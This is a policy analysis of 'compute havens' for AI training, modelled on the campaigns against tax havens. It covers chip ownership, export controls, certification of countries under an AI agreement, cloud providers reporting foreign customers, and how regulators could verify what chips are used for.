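In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the EU's share below 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. They often build in other countries, so a chip in Ireland may well have an American owner.

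Few tax havens host AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that six large public cloud companies, which rent computers to any customer, offered AI chips in 30 countries in October 2023. Of the 35 places on the OECD's 2000 list of tax havens, only Bahrain appears in this census, and its cloud data centres had no AI chips. Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland did have some, but these are large financial centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later census found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training models. Counts of public clouds leave out private data centres, which a restricted developer would probably prefer.

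A country can become a host quickly. No public cloud data centre in the United Arab Emirates offered AI chips in 2023, but in May 2025 the Emirates agreed with the United States on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts at the gigawatt-scale sites that developers have announced in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Many of these projects will probably be late or smaller than planned, but all six countries have far larger economies than a tax haven such as Vanuatu.

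### Imports that outsiders could cut off

Compute havens and small financial centres both sell services to foreigners, but they rely on different supplies. The timings below are rough judgements, except for the three to six years that operators keep their servers before replacing them, which comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| What a compute haven imports | Nearest equivalent for a small financial centre | When a cut-off would hurt a working data centre |
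|---|---|---|
| Chips and spare parts | Correspondent accounts at large foreign banks | Slowly, over three to six years |
| Software and updates | Access to payment networks | Within months |
| Customers | Foreign depositors and companies | At once, if one developer rents the whole site |
| Capital | Little, because clients bring the money | Mainly before construction |
| Skilled staff | Foreign lawyers, accountants and bankers | Within months |
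| Network links | Network links | At once for serving users, much later for training |
| Fuel or electricity, in some countries | Very little | Within days or weeks |
| Foreign owners' trust in the courts | Clients' trust in the courts | Before the next expansion |

No small state can make its own AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the cost of building a data centre.

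A bank uses its correspondent account every day, so losing it would stop its dollar business almost immediately, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody would replace them, a site that started with 20,000 would still have about 17,000 after three years. Its chips would fall behind the newest ones, which matters to a developer competing for customers but less to one that only wants to exceed a fixed limit.

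Suppliers could use offline licences or kill switches to keep a continuing hold over the chips they sell, which would make a data centre's dependence more like a bank's. A chip with an offline licence stops working unless an authority keeps renewing the licence. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such licences, and four include kill switches. However, the owner of a chip already in a haven could refuse to install either mechanism.

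Suppliers already have some leverage through software. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, surveyed the "sovereign AI" products that Nvidia, Microsoft and others sell to governments that want to rely less on foreigners. It found that these products often change how a country depends on its suppliers without ending the dependence. That dependence matters most for a country that rents a foreign company's models, because the models fall behind without updates. A developer that trains its own models could manage for longer with old software.

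Legal trust is harder for a compute haven to offer than for a tax haven. A depositor who lost confidence in the Cayman Islands' courts could move his money the same day, but the owner of a data centre cannot move the building, so it needs more confidence in the government before spending anything. It would also have to believe that the government would not close the site under foreign pressure, which small financial centres have often given in to.

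### A 20-megawatt site in a small state

Suppose a small state with a GDP of $5 billion hosts a 20-megawatt data centre with 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. A developer based in a country that has joined an AI agreement rents the whole site for training that the agreement forbids. Saudi Arabia's Humain has planned a first phase of about this size, with 18,000 newer chips, according to Epoch AI.

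Twenty megawatts is a little low for 20,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 megawatts for 10,000 of them, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data centres draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, which would be 28 megawatts for 20,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so about 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s would provide slightly more computing power than 20,000 H100s within 20 megawatts.

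How much the site matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain total number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at a precision common in training. If the developer gets 35 percent of that, the site does about 6 × 10^23 calculations a day. It would pass the lowest limit in two days and the middle one in 17, but would need four and a half years to reach the highest.

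Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a 20-megawatt site would earn up to $40 million a month, or $480 million a year, and most of it would go to the foreign owner of the chips. If the state sells the electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it takes in about $17.5 million a year. Another $15 million in rent and taxes would bring its total to a little over $32 million, which is less than 1 percent of its economy, whereas some tax havens feared losing up to a quarter of theirs.

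The levers from the tax campaigns would have very different effects on this site.

| Lever | Whom it would hurt | How soon | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The host government | At once, but reforms take longer | Weakly |
| Defensive measures | The developer, if it pays tax in a member state | A year or more, since parliaments must act | Partly |
| Market access | The developer and the owner of the chips | At once for sales, years for replacement chips | Strongly, if they sell to members |
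| Prosecution | The developer, the owner and their managers | Months | Strongly, if they have something to lose abroad |
| Reciprocal promises | The host government | Years | Possibly, because going first costs it little |
| Technical help | Nobody | Under a year | Only if the government is willing |

A listing would not deter the developer, which chose the country for its lax rules. It might matter to the government if the country also sells financial services, since banks and investors could see the listing as a sign of wider problems in the country.

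Defensive measures would cost the developer more. If its home country taxed profits at 25 percent and stopped it from deducting the $480 million in rent, the developer would owe an extra $120 million a year. A developer without taxable profits, like many young technology companies, would owe nothing extra for the time being.

Restricting market access would be more effective. Members could ban the sale of services based on models trained at unsupervised sites. If they could find out where a model was trained, its developer would lose its main customers as soon as the ban took effect. The ban would not deter a developer that wanted to use the model in secret or give it away.

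Prosecution could work within months, as it did against UBS. The developer has offices and managers in a member state. The owner of the chips probably does too, since five American companies own much of the world's AI computing power. If the owner were instead a small foreign firm with one American bank account, the case would be like Wegelin's.

The host government has less reason than a tax haven to wait for its rivals to act, because the chips could be rented to somebody else. An analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for AI chips will find customers "whatever the power costs". Members could afford to replace any income the state lost, which was never realistic for the Cayman Islands.

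Chip export controls come closest to FATCA's method, because they reach foreign firms through an American product those firms need. A US rule of November 2026 requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so this site could hold 27 times as much. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face losing future supplies. The US government may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access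 To Advanced AI Computing Power*. But the rule depends on where the customer is based, so an American developer could train whatever it liked on the site. The threatened loss of supplies also wouldn't affect chips already there. Smuggling may weaken the controls further, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

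Most of the strong forms of pressure act on the developer and the owner of the chips, so they would fail if neither had anything to lose in a member state. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in large markets tie companies to particular places, and that firms made up largely of AI agents would have fewer such ties. The last point is speculative for now, but a government or a rich individual could already pay for a site without needing foreign customers. Outsiders would then have to put pressure on the host itself.

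### Chips with no known owner or location

Members can only put pressure on a site if they know it exists. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 50 sites like the one above.

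Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The sites Epoch AI has located house only 15 percent of the chips. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so most of the other chips are probably in ordinary data centres it has not catalogued. Tax offices had the opposite problem, because they knew where the Swiss banks were but not whose money was in them.

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Facilities that large usually need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. A data centre a tenth of that size uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size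 and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Satellites would therefore probably find the 20-megawatt site unless its owner tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end difficult. Electricity records would help, since perhaps only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, but investigators would need the local utility's cooperation, which a government that wanted to shelter the site could refuse.

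### Hosts that can push back

A 20-megawatt site in a small state is the easy case for outside pressure. In June 2025, according to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to several companies, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states could receive 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips, helped by cheap energy, sovereign wealth funds and their agreements with the United States.

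Such hosts care about more than rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list advantages of having data centres at home, including military use, tax revenue and a say in international rules. They also think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do serious harm by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can. Caribbean banks could not threaten New York in a comparable way.

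The United States might also not want to use its power over a partner. Egan recommends building more AI infrastructure with friendly countries, as do Phillips-Robins and colleagues, partly to keep those countries from turning to China. A government that accepted this advice would hesitate to cut off the Emirates over a training run. But the fear of losing partners to China looks exaggerated at present. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a host that lost American supplies could not easily replace them.

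Building up an alternative host also takes time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. If several hosts accepted restrictions, campaigners would have perhaps two years before a newcomer could take over those hosts' business on a large scale, although a developer could move sooner to any data centre with spare chips.

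### How much leakage an AI limit can tolerate

A tax office that discovers a hidden account late can still collect the tax and a penalty. But if inspectors closed the 20-megawatt site a week after training ended, the developer would probably already have copied the model elsewhere, because a trained model is a file. Egan notes that capabilities spread especially fast when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Others can also train a cheaper model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation.

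Governments can reasonably call the campaign against hidden accounts a success even though some wealth still escapes tax, because the money they recover is worth the same however much stays hidden. But an AI agreement meant to stop anyone from building an especially dangerous model would fail if even one developer built it.

Suppose 20 sites abroad could break the limit and members bring 15 of them under supervision. If each unsupervised site has a 5 percent chance of hosting a forbidden run in a given year, the chance of at least one such run falls from 64 percent to 23 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, it falls only from almost 100 percent to 83 percent. Leakage is therefore most serious when the hosts that hold out are the most determined. This seems likely, since the less determined ones would give in first.

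The objection is weaker for agreements with more modest aims. If members mainly want to slow the whole field down or have most new models safety-tested, a few small sites outside the agreement would do limited damage. Those sites would also lag behind the largest legal ones, as long as members kept most of the chips.

### Two decades is too long

The OECD published its first report on tax havens in 1998, and most havens began automatic exchange in 2017 or 2018. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. On that trend, a training run that needs 20,000 chips today will need 10,000 in eight months, which is about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. After four years, the time between FATCA's passage and its first deductions, the same run would need about 300 chips, and the data centre would look like any other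 small commercial building.

The trend may slow, and the most capable models will probably still need very large sites. But members that want to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to continually lower their limit and look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.

A campaign against AI havens could move faster than the OECD did against tax havens. Much of the OECD's delay came from the American withdrawal in 2001 and the argument over the level playing field. The main suppliers of chips, memory and chipmaking machines are based in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. If those four governments agreed, they could stop new deliveries to a haven without waiting for other countries, though the chips already there would keep working.

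## Certifying and listing countries under an AI agreement

Before the main chip suppliers could cut off AI havens, they would have to decide which countries count as havens. The members of an AI agreement could write a test and list the places that fail it, as the OECD did, or they could certify the countries with adequate oversight and restrict trade with all the others.

### An organization that certifies countries

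Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers. The organization would check whether the country's law meets an agreed standard and whether its regulators can enforce it. As an example, the standard could require a country to license:

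- any model trained with more than 10^24 calculations;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which would have to account for the chips they buy and turn away unlicensed developers.

The proposal is modeled on aviation oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves any penalty to governments. If a country falls short, the American regulator can bar its airlines from the United States. Members of the AI organization would likewise refuse to import goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries.

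Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but a model can cross a border as a file, or its only trace may be in the design of a car. An import ban would probably work against a company that openly sells AI services, but much less well against one that uses a haven-trained model in its own laboratory.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. A haven's government could therefore protect a foreign developer by calling its work a state project.

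### Enforcement as a condition of certification

Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Suppose an agreement has 20 members, and refusing a haven's AI products costs a member 2 a year but makes every member safer by an amount worth 0.5. If all 20 refuse, each pays 2 and gains 10. But a member that quietly keeps buying saves 2 and loses only 0.5, so each is tempted to leave enforcement to the others.

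Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A member that stopped enforcing them would lose its certificate, and the other 19 would have to stop buying its AI products. If that cost it 30 a year, cheating to gain 1.5 would not be worthwhile. The others could not easily overlook the offence, because a member that kept trading with the offender would risk its own certificate. Governments that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to act together to change the rule, so the collective-action problem would now make enforcement more likely.

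The tax campaigns never made a country's good standing depend on penalising other countries. A country can get a good rating from the Global Forum without doing so, and each national parliament decides separately on the EU's defensive measures. FATCA comes closest to such a rule, since a bank that complies must deduct 30 percent from payments to banks that don't. Trager and colleagues note that some shipping agreements already require states to put enforcement into domestic law.

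The condition becomes a weakness if a large member leaves. Suppose 25 of the 30 comes from trade with one country. If that country withdrew, the others would have to give up the 25 or leave too and lose the remaining 5. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade, and that the stricter version would need more political will at the start. The organization would also have to be willing to withdraw certificates, and the EU's long patience with Türkiye suggests that members would hesitate when the offender is important.

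### How later proposals treat outsiders

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals made since then as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. It finds that they depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that is not yet reliable enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield and colleagues, cites the certification proposal and recommends a conditional treaty whose members could verify one another's compliance.

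Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a "compute haven" to a tax haven. It argues that chip-producing states would not sell their best chips to a country that undercut their security, regulation and competitiveness, so only a small group of states would need to take an active part. The argument is convincing for a small state that wants to build its first large data centre, but less so for a host that already has its chips or one that a supplier wants as an ally.

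Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would ban training AI with more than 10^24 calculations, as well as research that would make superintelligence easier to build.

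| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board with members from countries with and without leading AI developers | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Chip sales to outsiders | Members may refuse them, or may have to | Members normally refuse them |
| Trade in AI products | Members refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries | Members may impose sanctions on a country that works towards superintelligence |
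| Last resort | Loss of market access | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes |
| A member that leaves | Loses its certificate | Gives 12 months' notice and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters |

Under the draft treaty, non-members could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be watching those chips. The draft also encourages members to gather intelligence on dangerous work in other countries. Its provisions on force apply to members and non-members alike.

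Scher and colleagues include force because their treaty fails if anyone anywhere builds such a system. But the tax campaigns provide no evidence on whether threats of force would work. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The two proposals also differ in how they separate insiders from outsiders, since certification depends on a country's oversight and the draft treaty relies mainly on membership. Taiwan, the main chipmaker, would have trouble joining the treaty because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A certificate based on conduct would suit Taiwan better, although China might still object to an international body issuing one to Taiwan.

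Trager and colleagues think trade restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass the World Trade Organization's necessity test, though that would depend on their design. A small club of countries could start sooner than a global body, but countries that had no part in writing its standards would have less reason to accept them.

### The 1998 factors adapted to AI

The OECD's 1998 test for tax havens started with no or nominal tax, a condition that few places met. An equivalent test for AI would have to include both a lack of restrictions and the number of chips a country hosts, because most countries have no rules on frontier AI and most of those countries have no frontier AI either.

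An H100 chip does roughly 10^22 calculations a year in practice, on the assumptions used earlier for the 20-megawatt site. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 calculations, a country with fewer than about 900 of these chips could not break the limit within a year. If the limit were 10^24, about 90 chips would be enough to break it in a year, and many more countries would need a review.

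| 1998 factor | Version for an AI haven | How a country could pass on paper |
|---|---|---|
| No or nominal tax | It hosts enough chips to break the limit within a year and does not apply the limit to them | Pass a law that exempts "research" or state projects |
| No effective exchange of information | Its government can't find out who uses large clusters and for what, or won't tell other members | Sign information treaties but let trade-secret law block the answers |
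| Lack of transparency | Other members can't learn how it applied the rules to a particular site | Publish the law and keep its agreements with developers secret |
| No substantial activity required | Foreign developers use most of the computing power, and local people and firms use little of it | Reserve a token share for local firms |

The first criterion should be enough by itself. A zero-tax island that answers every request for tax information does limited harm to other countries' personal income taxes, but a country that openly reports a forbidden training run has still allowed it. The developer's home government could prosecute, but perhaps only after the model was finished.

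The second and third criteria matter most when a country's law looks adequate but outsiders need to know whether the country applies it. A "data embassy" like the kind Saudi Arabia has proposed could fail the second criterion if the host gave up its right to enter the building.

The fourth criterion replaces the OECD's substantial activities test with a test closer to ring-fencing. Foreign use is weak evidence because an ordinary cloud data centre in a small country may also serve mostly foreigners. Reviewers could use it to decide which sites to examine first, but they should never list a country because of it.

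### Three test cases

The first test case is a poor country with no AI law, no regulator and no large data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that most countries can't train or host frontier models. Without the chip condition, this country would look like a haven on each of the first three criteria. With it, the country is not relevant yet, much as the Global Forum excused developing countries without a financial centre from the first deadline for automatic exchange. Reviewers could wait until the country ordered chips, since a large data centre takes about two years to build.

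Certification could treat this country more harshly if, for example, it exports clothes designed with an American AI model. Trager and colleagues at one point would require certification for every country in an AI product's supply chain, and at another only for the country where the model was trained. Under the first version, the clothes might be banned because the exporting country has no certificate, even though nobody there could train a dangerous model. The second version seems better suited to the purpose.

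The second test case is a country that hosts 20,000 chips and has a strict law but no inspectors. It meets none of the criteria for a haven on paper, but it meets the first two in practice because its government doesn't know what the chips are doing. The Bahamas and the Seychelles were in a similar position on automatic exchange of tax information.

A country that can't supervise its data centres may need help more than punishment. Trager and colleagues would let a government ask the organization to monitor its data centres directly, although the government would still have to impose any penalties. The UN's aviation agency has given similar help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, the agency and experts from four countries trained local staff until they had resolved a serious safety concern. Offering free monitors would also help to distinguish governments that can't supervise their data centres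 from those that don't want to. A country that accepted could go on a grey list with a deadline, and one that refused could go on the blacklist.

The third test case is a large power that stays outside the agreement, hosts far more chips than the limit allows, and says its domestic rules are good enough. If those rules permit what the agreement forbids, it meets the first criterion. If it refuses to let anyone check, it also meets the second. The United States could count as a haven under these criteria, though not under the OECD's 1998 criteria.

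Penalizing a large power would be difficult because members would have to give up its AI products and perhaps its chips. They would be tempted to declare its rules equivalent, as happened with American tax rules in 2026. They could still publish an honest assessment and admit that they were not applying the penalties. Small hosts would complain about the double standard, but they could see its extent.

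Scher and colleagues avoid this case by making the United States and China the founding members. But their draft requires both countries to approve any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), so either could block a visit to its own data centres. The two of them might accept this, since each would keep its own intelligence services and receive everything the inspectors collect, but a third country would have to trust them both.

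### What a review would have to inspect

Certifying countries by counting their signed agreements, as the OECD did in 2009, would fail for AI even if a host signed with all the right countries. The 20-megawatt site would pass a limit of 10^25 calculations in 17 days, while foreign requests for American tax information typically took 50 to 200 days. The run would probably be over before the first answer arrived.

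Certifying countries by counting their laws would not be much better. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but admit that the Task Force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure. They want assessors to judge results too, as the Task Force does using 11 outcomes.

A review of practice could borrow its procedure from the Global Forum, but the assessors would have to look at different things. The draft treaty suggests most of them:

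- They would compare the country's register of chips with suppliers' sales records. Scher and colleagues would have members update the register every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead.
- They would visit sites of their own choosing and record how long it took to get in. The draft treaty gives a government 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection.
- They would ask the regulator what a particular cluster was doing in a particular week, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They would also check the cabling, since training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does.
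- They would look for evidence that the regulator had ever refused a licence, stopped a training run or fined an operator.
- They would ask whether employees can report violations without losing their jobs or going to prison.

Suppose suppliers' records show that the 20-megawatt site received 20,000 chips, but the country's register lists 17,000. The operator says the other 3,000 broke down over three years. That is plausible if 5 percent fail each year, but 3,000 working chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 calculations in 11 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction. A review of the country's laws alone would not reveal the discrepancy.

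Close inspection could also expose developers' secrets. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with the companies, partly so that the organization would see as little as possible of how the best models work. But assessors who saw only a regulator's reports could not tell whether the regulator had missed something. Countries with the leading developers would have the most secrets to protect, so they would probably restrict assessors' access the most.

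## Reporting the foreign customers of AI data centres

An assessor who visits a data centre needs a record of who used the chips and for how long. Tax authorities get a similar record of foreign account holders from banks, under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers, which could report on these customers much as banks do.

### A report on chip use

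| Exchange of account data | Possible version for computing |
|---|---|
| Banks report | Cloud providers report, and so does anyone who resells their capacity |
| They cover each foreign customer's account | They cover each foreign customer's use of AI chips |
| They check where the customer lives | They check the customer's identity, headquarters and parent company |
| They look for the people behind an investment company | They look for the company that will use the results |
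| They report the balance and the income | They report chip-hours, dates, the largest number of chips linked together and whether the work looked like training |
| The local tax authority sends the data to the customer's home country | The host's AI regulator sends the data to the regulator in the customer's home country |

An AI regulator would compare the provider's report with the training runs that the developer had declared, much as a tax office compares the bank's report with the customer's tax return. If a French developer declared 1 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) but providers in three countries reported 9 million, the French regulator would know to question that developer.

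Reporting would need a threshold. On the assumptions used for the 20-megawatt site, an H100 does about 1.3 × 10^18 calculations in an hour, so a training run of 10^25 calculations takes about 8 million chip-hours. Providers could report every foreign customer that used more than a hundredth of that in a year, or 80,000 chip-hours, which is about nine chips running all year. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs $160,000, so most small firms would fall below the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

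A yearly report would come too late to stop a training run. On the CRS calendar, data on a 17-day run in January 2027 would reach the home country by 30 September 2028, twenty months after the developer got its model. Providers would therefore also have to give notice in advance, for example when a customer reserves enough chips to reach the limit within 90 days. For a limit of 10^25 operations, that means about 3,700 H100s. The notice could list only the customer's registered name and parent company, the site, the number of chips, the dates and the customer's training licence number.

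Even these few facts are commercially sensitive, because a rival government could use them to work out when a company is about to finish a new model. Regulators might want to check how well a partner protects data before sending it any, as Switzerland does with tax data.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Banks already play this role in enforcing money-laundering rules, as do airlines when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board. Cloud providers would protect customers' models from theft, keep records of chip use, verify customers' claims and cut off those who break the rules.

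The proposal relies mostly on data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. Providers can probably use these data to tell a large training run from the use of a finished model, and to estimate how many calculations a customer has done. They cannot see what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, unless they look at the customer's code. A provider's report could therefore show that a run was too large, but it would give little evidence of whether the developer had tested the model properly.

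Heim and his co-authors would leave many of these records with the provider, which would hand them over when a government had legal grounds to ask. Only some cases, such as a large training run, might require a report without a request. Handing over records only on request has the same weakness as exchange of tax information on request. The proposal also does not work out how governments would share the data with one another.

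### What the United States has done since

The United States had already started to write such a rule. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces it to two executive orders, issued in January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and in October 2023 on AI. Under the draft that the Department of Commerce (2024) published in January 2024, American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The reports would have gone to the American government and, unlike those under the CRS, not to the customer's own. The draft also left out American customers, though Heim and his co-authors wanted to include those using enough computing power to build a frontier model.

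Providers objected to the draft rule, and the industry group i2Coalition asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that they be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. This is reasonable for facts a provider cannot see, such as a model's purpose. But providers measure chip-hours themselves, so relying on customers' figures for these would lose the main advantage of asking a third party. The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA's database of AI laws, and it does not appear to have taken effect since.

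Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips were renting them abroad. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth some $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

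The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, responded with its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's limit, equal to about 750 H100s, applies to linked data centres taken together, and also to a data centre that starts serving such companies after receiving its chips.

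Exporters now have to ask about a data centre's customers. They are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule does not require regular reports on customers to any government, and its limit applies to how many chips a customer can reach, not how long it uses them. A restricted company could run 750 H100s all year without triggering the rule and do about 8 × 10^24 calculations. That is just under a limit of 10^25 calculations, but the company would pass a limit of 10^24 in about six weeks.

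The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

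Other governments have done less. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The EU's environmental rules make data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use, but not their customers. No country appears to report regularly to another on who rents its AI chips.

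### Why banks report honestly

A bank has little to gain from hiding one customer. If it charges 1 percent on a €1 million account, it earns €10,000 a year, but lying to the authorities would risk the licence that all its other business depends on. This deters banks only if the risk is real, as the UBS case shows.

Like banks, cloud providers can lose some customers without much harm and need records for their own purposes. They are also much fewer than banks, so a regulator could supervise them more closely. But they are less reliable reporters, partly because they generally don't need a licence to rent out computers, so a regulator has none to withdraw. For security standards, Heim and his co-authors suggest that governments could register providers or tie their duties to a licence to buy AI chips. A reporting duty could work the same way.

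A single tenant can also matter far more to a data centre than a depositor does to a bank. If one developer rents a whole 20-megawatt site, an owner that reported it could lose all its income from the site. Some providers are also close partners of the developers they would have to report, as Microsoft is of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are of Anthropic. This gives them an interest in their customers' success that banks rarely have.

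### A developer that owns its data centre

Some developers do not rent computing power. Meta, for example, uses most of its own computing power itself. Heim and his co-authors would treat such a company as its own provider, so that it could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself. American taxpayers comply far less when nobody else reports their income, and a developer with a forbidden project would have a stronger motive to lie than most taxpayers do.

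Regulators would have to look for other outsiders who know something about the site. The most useful is probably the chip seller, which knows how many chips it delivered. With that number, a regulator can ask the owner to account for all the hours those chips could have run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version of this in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check parts of it, and the owner then has to show that the unexplained hours would not be enough for a forbidden run.

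The method demands very complete records. In most company accounts, a regulator would accept a 5 percent gap. But a site with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours a year. If the owner says the chips were idle for 5 percent of that time and cannot prove it, about 8.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for a run of 10^25 calculations.

Sellers have started to ask what happens to their chips, partly because the law may hold them responsible. Nvidia has told buyers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. But Nvidia's share of leading developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, as developers turn to competitors and to chips of their own, according to a JPMorgan estimate cited in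 NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If a developer designs its own chips, the regulator would have to get the numbers from the manufacturer, which in most cases is TSMC.

A power company could help test the owner's claim about idle chips, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. The company already meters the site and has no stake in the developer's model. But it cannot tell a forbidden run from a permitted one, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify the work from power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. A site with its own gas turbines may not use a power company.

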